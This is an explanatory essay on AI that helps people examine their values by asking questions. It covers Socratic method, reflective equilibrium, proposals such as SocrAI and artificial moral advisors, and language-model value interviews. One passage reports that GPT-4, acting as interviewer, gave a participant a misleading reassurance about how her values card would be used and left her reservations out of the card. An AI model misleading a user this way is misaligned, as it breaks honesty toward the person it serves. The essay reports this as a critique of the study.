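# AI that helps people examine their own values by asking questions

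## What reflection-assisting AI is and the ideas it rests on

Reflection-assisting AI is software that helps people work out what they value by asking them questions. It may interview a person about a hard decision, point out that two of their beliefs conflict, or ask them to explain how a policy they favour would work or to think an issue through from the other side. The person draws the conclusion. Most current designs use a language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, which learns from large amounts of text to reply in conversation. The ideas behind these designs are older and come mainly from Plato's dialogues and twentieth-century moral philosophy.

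Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home. He is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice since the new year, but his mind is clear. An advisory system would weigh the falls against his attachment to his house and recommend what to do. If it started from values she had given it, such as putting safety ahead of independence, it would be an artificial moral advisor. A system built to persuade would give her the best reasons for one side, perhaps that children owe their parents care at home. A Socratic assistant would ask her what her father wants, and whether it would change her mind if he understood the risk and still chose to stay.

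These replies divide the work between the woman and the system differently. With the advisor, she supplies the values, the system does the reasoning, and she accepts or rejects the result. With the persuader, the conclusion is fixed before she types anything. With the Socratic assistant, she does the reasoning herself, while the system chooses what she reasons about next. Lara and Deckers (2019) proposed this kind of assistant in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, with the user having the first and the final word.

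### Refutation and midwifery

The word "Socratic" covers two quite different procedures. The better known is refutation, in Greek *elenchos*. *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), a survey of the scholarship, begins with a 1983 article in which Gregory Vlastos broke refutation into steps. Someone asserts a claim, *p*, as their own opinion. Socrates gets them to agree to further premises, *q* and *r*, which he uses without arguing for them. He then shows, and the other person admits, that *q* and *r* together entail that *p* is false, and he declares *p* refuted. In the *Charmides*, for instance, a young man named Charmides says that sound-mindedness is restraint. He also agrees that sound-mindedness is always a fine thing and that restraint sometimes is not, so sound-mindedness cannot be restraint.

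The daughter could be questioned in the same way. She says that she ought to move her father regardless of what he wants, because his safety comes first (*p*). Discussing the heart operation he refused last year, she says that nobody may overrule a clear-minded adult on risks to his own life (*q*). She also grants that his mind is clear and that he has chosen to stay where he is (*r*), which makes her three claims inconsistent.

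She can resolve the contradiction by giving up either *p* or *q*. She might decide that *q* was too sweeping, since an operation endangers only the patient while a fall at three in the morning brings out the whole family. Charmides, too, could have withdrawn one of his premises. Vlastos called this the problem of the elenchus. Socrates claims to have proved a thesis false when he has shown only that it conflicts with premises he has given no reason to accept. Vlastos's solution was to credit Socrates with the strong assumption that anyone with a false moral belief also holds true beliefs that entail its negation. If *p* were false, a person who gave up *q* to keep it would still hold other beliefs that contradicted it. Richard Kraut replied in the same year that every argument has to start from some unargued premise, and that Socrates's premises need only be compelling on their face. He also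 thought it would be arrogant of Socrates to suppose that he could never run out of arguments. Vlastos then conceded that only one dialogue, the *Gorgias*, supports the strong assumption.

*Socratic philosophizing* also covers Hugh Benson's more modest reading, in which Socrates exposes an inconsistency among someone's beliefs and so undermines their claim to know. This reading is safer for a designer, because an assistant that tells the daughter her claim is refuted has chosen *q* and *r* over *p*, which is a moral position. If the assistant instead points out that the three are inconsistent and asks which she is least willing to give up, the choice stays with her.

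The other model comes from the *Theaetetus*, in which Socrates talks with a young mathematician who can't say what knowledge is but keeps worrying about it. Socrates tells the young man that he, the young man, is in labour. Socrates, a midwife's son, claims to practise his mother's art on minds. In the Perseus Digital Library's translation, he describes himself as "sterile in point of wisdom", with no ideas of his own to pass on, and says that people who make progress in his company do so because of what they find in themselves.

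In *Socratic midwifery, Platonic inspiration*, the classicist Burnyeat (2012) argues that Plato invented Socrates' comparison of himself to a midwife. He also shows how the comparison changes the order of work. In the earlier dialogues, people promptly offer a definition and Socrates tests it. Theaetetus hesitates, and when he ventures that knowledge is perception, Socrates spends a long time working out what that answer would commit him to before testing it. On Burnyeat's account, Theaetetus already has the words, but he must follow their implications and compare them with his other beliefs to find out whether he believes them. He gains self-knowledge, including knowledge of what he does not know.

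A midwife's questions would suit the daughter if she had no thesis to refute and could say only that the idea of the care home made her feel sick. Asked when the feeling is worst, she might say it is when she drives past the place. A few questions later, she might say that she once promised her father she would never put him in a home.

The midwife is gentler than the refuter but still active. Socrates says that the greatest part of his art is telling real offspring from false, and that some people have been ready to bite him for taking the false ones away. Burnyeat points out that he also gives Theaetetus other thinkers' doctrines to help the birth along. So even a questioner with no wisdom of his own decides which ideas the other person tries out and helps decide which survive. The metaphor also does not imply that the other person already has an answer. All of Theaetetus's attempts to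 define knowledge fail, and he leaves with only a better sense of his own ignorance. An assistant on this model should therefore allow for users who have no settled view to discover.

### Reflective equilibrium

Both procedures can leave a person with a conflict among their own beliefs and no instructions for resolving it. In moral philosophy's standard account, the person might resolve it by adjusting their judgements and principles to each other until they fit together. John Rawls named the resulting state reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he used the method to work out principles for a just society. He called it an equilibrium because the principles and judgements coincide, and reflective because the person knows which principles the judgements follow from and what those principles rest on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes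 it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

The process starts from considered judgements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people make these when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. One of Rawls's examples is the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust. He treated such convictions as "provisional fixed points", which any theory of justice ought to fit but which remain open to revision. The conditions are hard to meet for anyone with a real decision to make. The daughter is upset, and she stands to gain or lose whichever way she decides. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout from a Harvard philosophy course, questions the conditions themselves, because a judgement made in moral outrage may track a serious wrong better than one made in calm.

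The handout also reduces reflective equilibrium to a few steps. A person collects their moral judgements, filters out the unreliable ones, and proposes principles that would account for the rest. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises one of them, and repeats this until no conflict remains. The steps don't include a way to choose which one to revise, which is the difficulty Vlastos found in refutation. In reflective equilibrium, the person makes this choice deliberately and can reverse it later.

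The daughter's promise is a small example of the method. Her principle that people must keep their promises conflicts with her judgement that it would not be wrong to move her father, now that she cannot lift him when he falls. She first loosens the principle so that a promise binds unless keeping it has become much harder than either side foresaw. In that case, the person who made the promise must give the other a chance to release them before breaking it. This seems right to her for other promises too. But her original judgement still conflicts with the amended principle, because she has not yet spoken to her father. So she changes the judgement too, and now thinks that moving him may be permissible, but not without asking him first. This judgement agrees with her principle, and she can explain why.

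She has reached a narrow reflective equilibrium. She considered only a principle close to what she already thought and smoothed out the discrepancies. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the narrow version to a grammar, which describes a competence that speakers already have. In a wide reflective equilibrium, the person also weighs rival moral views and the arguments for them. Most accounts, following the philosopher Norman Daniels, add background theories from outside the immediate question. To reach a wide equilibrium, the daughter would have to consider the view that promises matter only for the good they do everyone concerned, including her own children. She would also need some idea of what promises are for and some facts about how often people fall in care homes. Her view might change altogether.

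No one completes that programme, and Rawls himself doubted that anyone could survey every view to which their judgements might plausibly conform. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) proposes that people and AI systems reflect on values together. It builds on the wide version but cautions that this version provides nothing like an algorithm for moral decisions. Philosophers have also modelled a simplified form of the process mathematically.

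An older objection is that beliefs can fit together and still be wrong. Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral beliefs a person starts with are credible, and someone with monstrous convictions might make them perfectly coherent. Defenders answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the wide version exposes those convictions to all the relevant arguments, and that surviving them gives the convictions some credibility. This is a fair defense of wide equilibrium but a much weaker one of the narrow kind, and a twenty-minute conversation with a chatbot will usually end closer to the narrow kind.

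People will not adjust some of their commitments (the moral judgements and principles they accept at a given time) to fit the others. A protected value, also called a sacred value, is one that its holder says must not be traded for money or other ordinary goods. For example, someone might refuse to sell a family grave at any price, or to accept the loss of a species in return for any number of jobs. Rawls similarly says in *A Theory of Justice* that the rights secured by justice cannot be bargained away in politics. If the daughter sees her promise this way, she might find it insulting to be asked what could outweigh it.

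### How a program comes to ask questions

Programs that question people are almost as old as conversational software. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords, swapped the pronouns and fitted the rest into a template, so a remark about being unhappy might come back as a question about the unhappiness. People confided in it anyway, which troubled Weizenbaum. ELIZA did not represent the meaning of sentences, so it could not have detected the conflict between what the daughter said about the operation and what she said about the move.

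A language model can be good at noticing such things, and developers can get it to ask about them through instructions and training. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model a text containing the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, and the model generates a reply by continuing that text. The instructions might tell it to ask one question at a time, to recommend nothing, and to return to any earlier statement that conflicts with the latest one. It can do this because the text includes the earlier conversation, so a question in the twentieth exchange can refer to a remark from the third. Once a conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can take in, the early remarks are lost unless the software has stored them. How reliably the model follows its instructions depends on its training, in which developers show it sample conversations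 and then reinforce the replies that human raters or other models score highly. If the raters prefer direct answers, the model will tend to give them, and it may stop following an instruction to ask questions as the conversation goes on. Developers who want a model that keeps asking questions can train it on conversations in which the good reply was a question.

Reflection-assisting AI has four parts, which designers use alone or together. For example, a daughter might be deciding whether to move her father into a care home after two falls, when he wants to stay where he is. Value elicitation draws out what she cares about, such as by asking whether she fears another fall or her father's anger more. A conflict check compares her commitments to see whether they clash. An explanation prompt asks her to explain step by step how living in the care home would make him safer. A consider-the-opposite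 prompt asks her to suppose that he is right to stay, and to say how she would then see the two falls.

Each part also lets the assistant steer the user. Steering here means any systematic effect of the assistant's choices on the user's conclusion, intended or not. The theory of reflective equilibrium gives reason to take this seriously, since Rawls accepted that the course of a person's reflection may affect the principles they settle on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of moral cases swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. The daughter has no such expertise, and the assistant's first question led her to start with her father's wishes. If it had asked how she has been sleeping since the second fall, she would have started with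 her own exhaustion and might have reached a different decision.

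## Proposals for an AI that questions instead of advising

Lara and Deckers, the philosophers who first proposed a Socratic assistant, worried more about software doing people's moral reasoning for them than about software steering them. In the extreme case, which they call "exhaustive" enhancement, a machine would decide what is right and people would obey it. Few philosophers defend this. The more serious alternative to their proposal is an artificial moral advisor, which leaves the final decision to the user.

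### The case for an advisor

Savulescu and Maslen proposed an AI advisor fitted to each user in a 2015 chapter on "moral AI". The user chooses and ranks values from a broad list, and the system recommends whatever best fits the ranking. It also warns the user of anything in their body or surroundings that might impair their judgement. *AI Moral Enhancement* (Volkman and Gabriels, 2023) quotes the chapter's central claim that such an advisor would preserve a plurality of moral values and make people more autonomous by helping them overcome their "natural psychological limitations". Someone who ranks honesty above kindness would get different advice from someone who ranks kindness higher, and both would act more faithfully on their own views than they could unaided.

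Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack the facts or the time to use them, bias distorts their judgements, and weakness of will stops them from acting on the judgements they do reach. They give the example of someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up, so often puts it in the wrong one.

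Giubilini and Savulescu's remedy adapts an idea from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who explained moral statements by how an "ideal observer" would react to them. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold all the facts in mind at once, has no personal stake, feels no passion, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. No human fits this description, but Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer. Unlike Firth's observer, theirs would give conditional advice, telling users what they ought to do if they hold certain principles. The software would gather information, model it according to the user's criteria and return the best option, much as an existing American app finds restaurants that serve vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food.

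Many people can't state their principles, so the advisor could ask what they think is right in various circumstances, store the answers and work out rules from them. A user could also pick a ready-made version, such as one programmed by Catholic experts for people who want to be good Catholics but are unsure what that requires. In every version, a panel of moral experts would set basic limits. The advisor would not recommend killing or stealing, for instance, even though Giubilini and Savulescu grant that either may occasionally be right.

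The case for advising instead of questioning is strongest when a person's values are settled and the facts are hard to get. A shopper who wants eggs from well-treated hens needs to know which box to trust, and asking her why she cares about hens would only delay her.

### Two objections to the advisor

Lara and Deckers's first objection is that the user remains passive once she has chosen her values. She doesn't need to understand how the recommendation follows from them, so if the machine stopped working, she might make no better decisions than she did before using it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes a similar doubt from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks it is easier to use AI to act as if we had some special intelligence than to be truly enhanced by it.

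Their second objection is that nothing leads the user to question the values she chose. She can re-rank them whenever she likes, but people are reluctant to change their values. Lara and Deckers expect them to be even more reluctant when a seemingly reliable machine has based its advice on those values. Savulescu and Maslen acknowledged that their system might encourage deference more than "deeper reflection".

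Giubilini and Savulescu have a partial answer to the second objection. Suppose a user tells the advisor that she is a utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is the one that does the most good overall, and it advises her to give away half her income. If she finds that too much, she might give a third instead, adopt a milder utilitarianism or abandon the theory. Advice that conflicts with her intuitions would thus push her towards reflective equilibrium. But a user who is comfortable with her ranking of values will get advice she is comfortable with, and will have no reason to re-examine the ranking. Neither side has evidence of how often users would revise their values. The objection about passivity is harder to answer, because even a user who re-ranked her values every week would leave the reasoning to the machine.

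Both kinds of system may ask questions, but they use the answers differently. The advisor asks until it has enough information to make a recommendation. With the assistant that Lara and Deckers propose, the user offers a first solution to the problem, and the assistant questions it in stages so that the user can improve it. This assistant has no list of values to fill in.

Older teaching software offers precedents for this approach. One program presented the case of Dax Cowart, who was severely burned in an accident and insisted on his right to stop treatment. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. The program periodically asked them whether Cowart should be allowed to die, then showed them material that might make them reconsider.

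### Six functions

The first of the proposed assistant's six functions is empirical support. The assistant checks the user's factual claims against large bodies of data, because facts can refute a premise of a moral judgement even though they can't fully establish the judgement. Lara and Deckers want it to "require" the user to modify a judgement that lacks an empirical basis, although the assistant is supposed to leave the user in charge.

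The assistant next helps the user clarify concepts. People often disagree about a moral question because they use the same word to mean different things, and words such as "death", "guilt" and "person" already carry moral assumptions. The assistant asks what the user means by a word and whether they know its other meanings, which it takes from dictionaries, records of usage and the work of specialists in ethics.

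For the third function, argumentative logic, the assistant sets out the user's argument formally or compares it with a list of common fallacies. It also looks for clashes between the user's reasons. A user might defend one action because it makes everyone happier, and another because it respects a person, regardless of its effect on everyone's happiness. Lara and Deckers would have the assistant ask for a higher criterion that reconciles the two reasons. This request goes beyond logic, because some moral theories, including W. D. Ross's, recognise several basic duties and no master rule for ranking them. A follower of Ross could reasonably decline to supply such a criterion.

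The fourth function is to test ethical plausibility. The assistant tells the user what the main moral theories imply about the issue. Because a valid argument can still reach an absurd conclusion, it also points out when the user has moved far from common sense or the law. One sample question is whether the user knows that one of their values is uncommon. Someone could have asked early opponents of slavery the same question, and Lara and Deckers cite changed views of slavery as a reason not to let a machine keep morality from changing.

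The assistant would also make users aware of their personal limitations, an idea from Savulescu and Maslen. Sensors would track things like sleep, meals, hormone levels, drugs, heat and noise, and the assistant would warn users when it was a bad time to make an important decision.

Finally, the assistant helps the user carry out the decision, a role modeled on software that helps doctors choose a treatment. Once the user has decided what is right, the assistant works out how different ways of doing it would affect other people and recommends the one that best fits the decision. This is advice, but only about how to carry out what the user has decided.

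This invented exchange shows four of the functions. A man tells the assistant that his neighbour, who is 81, has scraped two parked cars since the spring and can no longer read the house numbers across the street. The man wonders whether to report him to the licensing authority. "But they'd take his licence away the next day," he writes, "and I don't inform on people." The assistant asks whether he has checked what happens after a report, since some authorities begin with an eye test. He hasn't. The assistant then asks what he means by informing, and whether it would still be informing if he told his neighbour first. He thinks about this and says no, because what he hates is going behind someone's back.

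He mentioned earlier that he once told his manager a colleague was driving a forklift drunk, without warning the colleague. The assistant now asks whether that was wrong too. "Of course not," he replies, "he could have killed someone." A minute later he adds that his neighbour could kill someone too. The assistant points out that it is 1:20 in the morning and that he argued with the neighbour about a hedge the previous afternoon, and asks whether he would rather decide tomorrow.

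The question about the eye test provides empirical support, and the one about informing is meant to clarify a concept. The forklift question tests his logic, and the questions about the late hour and the hedge concern his personal limitations. The assistant hasn't recommended an answer to his dilemma, but its forklift question has strongly influenced his thinking.

### SocrAI

In a later article, *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) named the assistant SocrAI and added cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what another person thinks and feels. He distinguishes it from compassion, which includes a wish to help, because he wants SocrAI to teach people how to reason without promoting any particular moral value. He argues that this would make the assistant neutral.

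SocrAI would exercise users' cognitive empathy through virtual reality. The man with the dangerous neighbour might spend an afternoon as an old man without a car, two miles from the nearest shop. The simulation would represent a role rather than the neighbour himself, because Lara thinks a particular personality would introduce bias. But he also expects users to take other people's perspectives more seriously after such an experience, and to be more inclined to act accordingly. An experience vivid enough to do this would probably also influence the man's sympathies.

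Programmers give SocrAI fixed standards of good reasoning, such as factual accuracy and valid argument, which it applies to each answer. It also learns from experience how to hold a better conversation. For example, it might learn that correcting a vague word at once is less useful than following the user's argument to the end and letting the vagueness cause problems there.

Lara thinks this combination is safer in SocrAI than in a machine that has to act morally, because moral principles often conflict and standards of reasoning seldom do. He also sees no danger in what SocrAI might learn, because its only aim is to elicit better arguments from people. He seems to dismiss the risk too quickly. A program that learned from the quality of users' arguments might find that some conclusions are easier to defend and lead people towards those. It might also weaken convictions that people hold for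 good reasons but can't put into words.

Lara suggested building on Project Debater, an IBM system that debates people, and GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. He warned that developers would have to redirect both from winning arguments to helping users reason. He also expected conversation to be the weak point, because the virtual assistants of the time were slow and missed much of what people left unsaid. Language models have since become far better at conversation.

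### Authority machines and inspiration machines

An assistant that asks questions can still tell people what to think. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, explain why with a story about two friends, Sonja and Rahij, who are deciding whether to go for a walk. If Rahij says that it is raining and Sonja takes his word for it, she has learned by deference. If he points to the window and she looks for herself, she has learned by what they call inspiration. She forms the same belief either way, but in the second case it doesn't depend on whether Rahij is trustworthy.

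An authority machine gives moral advice for users to accept on trust, while an inspiration machine gives them something to think through. Landes and colleagues prefer inspiration machines for moral questions for several reasons. Someone who understands why it is wrong to steal from a friend can judge a new case, but someone who has only heard that it is wrong may not be able to. People who always defer also leave moral thinking to the rest of their community. And virtue takes practice, so people who hand over their decisions may lose the skill of making them.

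Whether a machine questions or advises depends on more than the wording of its replies. Most diners would take "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" as a judgment on their choice. Several of Lara and Deckers's sample questions have the same problem, such as whether the user is aware that two of their assertions are contradictory. But a flat statement may prompt reflection. Landes and colleagues imagine a machine that asserts that eating steak is right because it will bring the user the most pleasure. A user who has never put that reason into words might realize on reading it that she doesn't believe it. What matters is whether she treats the output as something to examine, which a designer can influence but not guarantee.

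The user also has to think the output is worth examining. In another of their examples, Sonja, a researcher, has made a statistical mistake. She laughs when a colleague who always jokes about her statistics asks whether she ran the right tests, but she has reason to go back and check when a colleague trained in statistics asks the same thing. An assistant needs some of that second colleague's credibility, and Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, think SocrAI could have it. They define a moral expert as someone who can explain the reasons behind different courses of action, not just say which to take, and they argue that SocrAI qualifies. But a user who believes she is talking to an expert may start guessing which answer the expert wants. Landes and colleagues recognise that an inspiration machine must be credible without becoming an authority, though they leave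 open how to build one.

Landes and colleagues also count iSAGE, which Giubilini and other philosophers proposed in 2024, as an inspiration machine. Developers would adapt a language model to one person's past views and decisions, making it a "digital ethical twin". The twin would infer the person's current values and extrapolate from them to give advice about new decisions. Landes and colleagues value iSAGE because it could show people whether their choices match their values. Yet their argument against Savulescu and Maslen's advisor seems to apply here too. They point out that people tend to think their own values better than everyone else's, and so may readily defer to a machine that runs on those values. A twin built from someone's whole history would be even harder to doubt. It would also be a poor guide for anyone trying to change. If the man with the neighbour has kept quiet all his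 life and is ashamed of it, the twin will infer from his record that he should keep quiet again.

### Several questioners instead of one

Volkman and Gabriels find a dilemma in any system that assists moral decisions. If it only helps people act on the values they already have, it improves them very little, and someone with bad values may become more consistently wrong. If it pushes users towards better values, those who don't share them must either do as they are told or carry on as before.

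They think Lara and Deckers are right to propose dialogue but wrong to want a questioner with no outlook of its own. The real Socrates had convictions, they write: "He was a philosopher, not a neutral librarian." In their view, people have made moral progress by arguing with others who hold definite and conflicting positions, and by reading those people's books.

So Volkman and Gabriels propose a set of AI mentors, each trained in a different wisdom tradition. Virtual versions of Epictetus, Confucius and Socrates would argue with the user and with one another, and the user would co-write and edit the growing transcript. About the neighbour, Epictetus might ask the man which parts of the situation are up to him, while Confucius might ask how to correct an older man without shaming him. Developers could build the mentors one at a time. Volkman and Gabriels point to a version of GPT-3 trained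 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose output even experts on Dennett often mistook for his own writing. They would judge the mentors as a teacher judges a philosophy course, by whether users come to discuss moral questions with more clarity, cogency, depth and sensitivity. They say that whether a mentor could achieve this is an empirical matter.

The advantage of this design is that users can see each mentor's slant and allow for it. But someone must choose which traditions to include, and a user who likes Epictetus may never consult the other mentors. It also takes a lot of effort to use. Volkman and Gabriels readily accept this, saying that the philosopher's proper role is to make things harder.

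### Would it change conduct, and would anyone use it?

Suppose the man decides that he ought to report his neighbour, and then doesn't. Lara and Deckers concede that their assistant can directly remedy only limits of reasoning, and that strong emotion or a weak will may still keep people from acting on a sound judgement. They reply that a good argument can change how people feel, and that people will take pride in a decision they reached themselves. Lara adds that an argument motivates people more when they have worked for it. The man may also have a practical problem, such as not knowing how to raise the subject with his neighbour, and the sixth function could help him with that.

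This reply matters a great deal for Landes and colleagues, because they count something as moral enhancement only if it improves people's motives. While discussing a different point, Volkman and Gabriels cite mixed evidence on whether arguments change people's minds. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, consensually and with contraception. Most condemned it at once and then looked for reasons. Many held to their verdict even after every reason had failed, though some changed their minds when they had more time and heard a good argument. So arguments can change people's judgements, but strong intuitions often persist. Haidt studied judgements rather than conduct. None of these proposals includes a test of whether an assistant's questions change what people do.

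Lara has also given up one way of motivating users. In the earlier article, he and Deckers suggested that people would trust an assistant more if its "personality" and language resembled their own. By 2021 he wanted designers to avoid such techniques, because emotional affinity could make users dependent on the assistant or easy for a malicious designer to manipulate. This protects users' autonomy, but it means SocrAI has to rely more heavily on argument to motivate them.

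People may also refuse to be questioned. Lara notes that Socrates' partners in the early dialogues often became tense and hostile. He hopes people will respond better to the midwife's manner. Students in a seminar will put up with hard questions partly because they are inquiring together, and he doubts that people can feel such a bond with a machine. But he thinks a shy or irritable person might find a machine easier to face than a human teacher. He accepts that SocrAI will appeal only to those who share, to some extent, Socrates' belief that the unexamined life is not worth living. Landes and colleagues write that being confronted with one's own inconsistencies is "uncomfortable or even infuriating", and observe that people expect artificial assistants to make life easier.

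This concession narrows the project, because Lara and Deckers introduced it as a response to lying, corruption, racism and murder, and the people responsible for these are unlikely to sit through an hour of questions about their reasons. A more modest use is still possible, since willingness may depend on the occasion as much as on the person. Someone who would close the app in a supermarket might answer its questions until midnight after her father's second fall.

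## Interviews by language models that draw out a person's values

An assistant needs a description of a person's values before it can test them. Asking directly seldom produces a useful description, because people tend to answer with a single word such as "family" or with a rule they have heard others repeat. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed an interview to draw out more than these answers and had a language model conduct it. They wanted material for training chatbots to handle moral questions, but the interview also makes people examine their own choices, and participants said it gave them a better idea of what was important to them.

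### Values as what people attend to

Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of such criteria that a person often attends to together in a certain kind of choice and thinks of as part of living well.

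Klingefjord and colleagues focus on what people attend to because a single word can hide large differences. One person who values honesty watches for the limits of her evidence, another for phrases that could mislead, and a third for a bodily sense that she doesn't mean what she is saying. The researchers treat these as three values. Developers can also check a chatbot's reply against a list of what to attend to, which they can't do with a word like "freedom" or "tradition". Klingefjord and colleagues expect people to find it harder to pick up such a list than a slogan from a rousing speech, since people learn what to attend to by making the choices themselves.

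This definition suits some moral convictions better than others. Someone who rules out abortion because she thinks it is murder may not be attending to anything more specific than that. Klingefjord and colleagues class "Abortion is Murder" as an ideological statement, and their interviewer looks for a more personal value behind it. There may be one, but the search may also replace her belief about what is wrong with an account of how she likes to make decisions.

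### From question to card

The interviewer was OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant picked one of three messages a user might send ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The participant said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, and GPT-4 then asked about that answer, using one or more of four strategies.

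The daughter deciding about the care home could go through the same interview. The model would usually begin by asking what she pays attention to when she makes similar choices for her father. If she replied with a rule, such as "you don't put your parents in a home", it would ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If she couldn't say, it would ask about a time when she lived by the rule. She might remember the month after her mother died, when she stopped giving her father advice and just cooked supper with him. If she couldn't think of a time, the model would ask about someone she looks up to. She might name an aunt who could always tell when her father wanted company, and the model would ask what the aunt would notice now.

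The model then checks that the things she has named matter to her for their own sake. Parking at the care home wouldn't count, even if it affected her choice. A separate prompt turns the rest into a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Hers might be called "Keeping him company" and list the moments when her father wants someone there but won't ask. She can change the card until she is satisfied. In the study, 97% of participants got a card.

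Before showing a participant a new card, the software searched the existing cards for one with the same meaning, a step participants didn't see. If it found a match, it displayed that card instead and asked how well it represented the person. Participants could therefore approve a card that the model had written from someone else's interview. When Klingefjord and colleagues asked about these merged cards afterwards, 95% of participants felt well represented by theirs.

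In one published transcript, the card the model offered was very different from the participant's first answer. The participant, a Christian, began by writing that abortion is murder and that a girl considering one shouldn't have it. When the model asked about her own experience, she said she had once thought she was pregnant, in college, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She said her faith had since matured, and she now thought about how others would feel and looked to the Bible for guidance. The model offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", which contained an instruction for ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

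She agreed, but only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The model replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone, and asked if she was now satisfied. She said no. It then asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT. "Yes but only with fellow Christians," she wrote, and the model thanked her for submitting her value. The card left out both this reservation and her claim that abortion is killing. The model's reassurance was also misleading, because the exercise was meant to collect values to guide ChatGPT's replies to other people.

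### The moral graph

To show which value a chatbot should follow when several apply, Klingefjord and colleagues arranged the cards in a moral graph, a network in which an arrow from one card to another means that people consider the second wiser in a particular context. In their sense of "wiser", someone who learns to choose by the wiser value no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the other or balances it with something else that matters.

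To collect these judgements, Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories about imaginary people who moved from one value to another. In the homework case, one card was about inspiring discipline and another about igniting curiosity. The narrator realizes that she wanted discipline for the sake of achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can be a more powerful way to reach them. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers added an arrow to the graph. They then ranked the cards with PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, which lets votes accumulate along a chain. If people judge card B wiser than card A, and card C wiser than card B, the votes for B also raise the rank of C.

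The study recruited 500 people to match the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the group produced 85 distinct cards and 100 arrows. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented by the process. Participants also saw their own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their card's position was fair. People who had started with slogans were no less likely than others to say that their values expressed what they cared about.

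These figures are high for questions this divisive, but they measure satisfaction. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the 89% as people who endorsed the wiser card ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim than saying they found their own card's position fair. The stories may also have contributed to the agreement. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. It would be just as easy to write a story about a parent who learns that curiosity is not enough without discipline.

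The Christian participant's card ended up in a part of the graph where the top card was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under this card, ChatGPT should consider the person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a further reduction in ideology. The participant might reply that her objection to abortion had disappeared in two steps.

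### Questions chosen to predict answers

A language model can also interview people solely to predict their judgments. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), first released as a preprint in 2023, describes one such method, called generative active task elicitation. The model asks questions and uses the transcript to predict how the person would judge new cases, without producing a card for the person to approve.

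Li and colleagues express the goal as a formula. Let *f* be the person's own judgements, *s* the transcript of the interview, and *f̂(s)* the model's predictions after reading it. A good interview keeps this sum small, on average across people:

α · *C(s)* + β · *A(f, f̂(s))*

Here *C(s)* is the effort the interview requires from the person, such as the number of words typed, and *A* is the gap between the person's judgements and the predictions. The weights α and β set how much each part counts. The formula has no term for what the person learns, so an interview that taught the daughter nothing about herself would score as well as one that taught her a great deal, if both required the same effort and led to equally good predictions.

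In the experiments, Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, rather than optimizing the formula directly. Each participant had five minutes. Depending on the group, the model made up cases for the participant to judge, asked yes-or-no questions or asked open ones. A comparison group wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. Li and colleagues had also tried free conversation, but the model repeated itself or followed up on the latest answer and strayed from the task.

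One of the three tasks was about when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. After the interview, participants judged 28 cases, including one where the thief is hungry and one where someone had earlier stolen the bread from the thief. The main measure was the probability the model assigned to each participant's actual answer. If it put the chance of a "yes" at 80%, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Interviews also scored better if the predictions improved quickly.

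The experiments had 388 participants. Models predicted which articles people would like, and which email addresses they would consider valid, more accurately after asking them open questions than after reading paragraphs they had written. On the moral task, which was about stealing bread, the two methods did about equally well. Each method had only 20 to 30 participants per task, so the experiments could easily have missed a small advantage, and Li and colleagues call the moral task "very simplistic". Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less. The results are reasonable evidence that such questions help a model learn people's tastes, but not yet that they work better than a paragraph for moral views.

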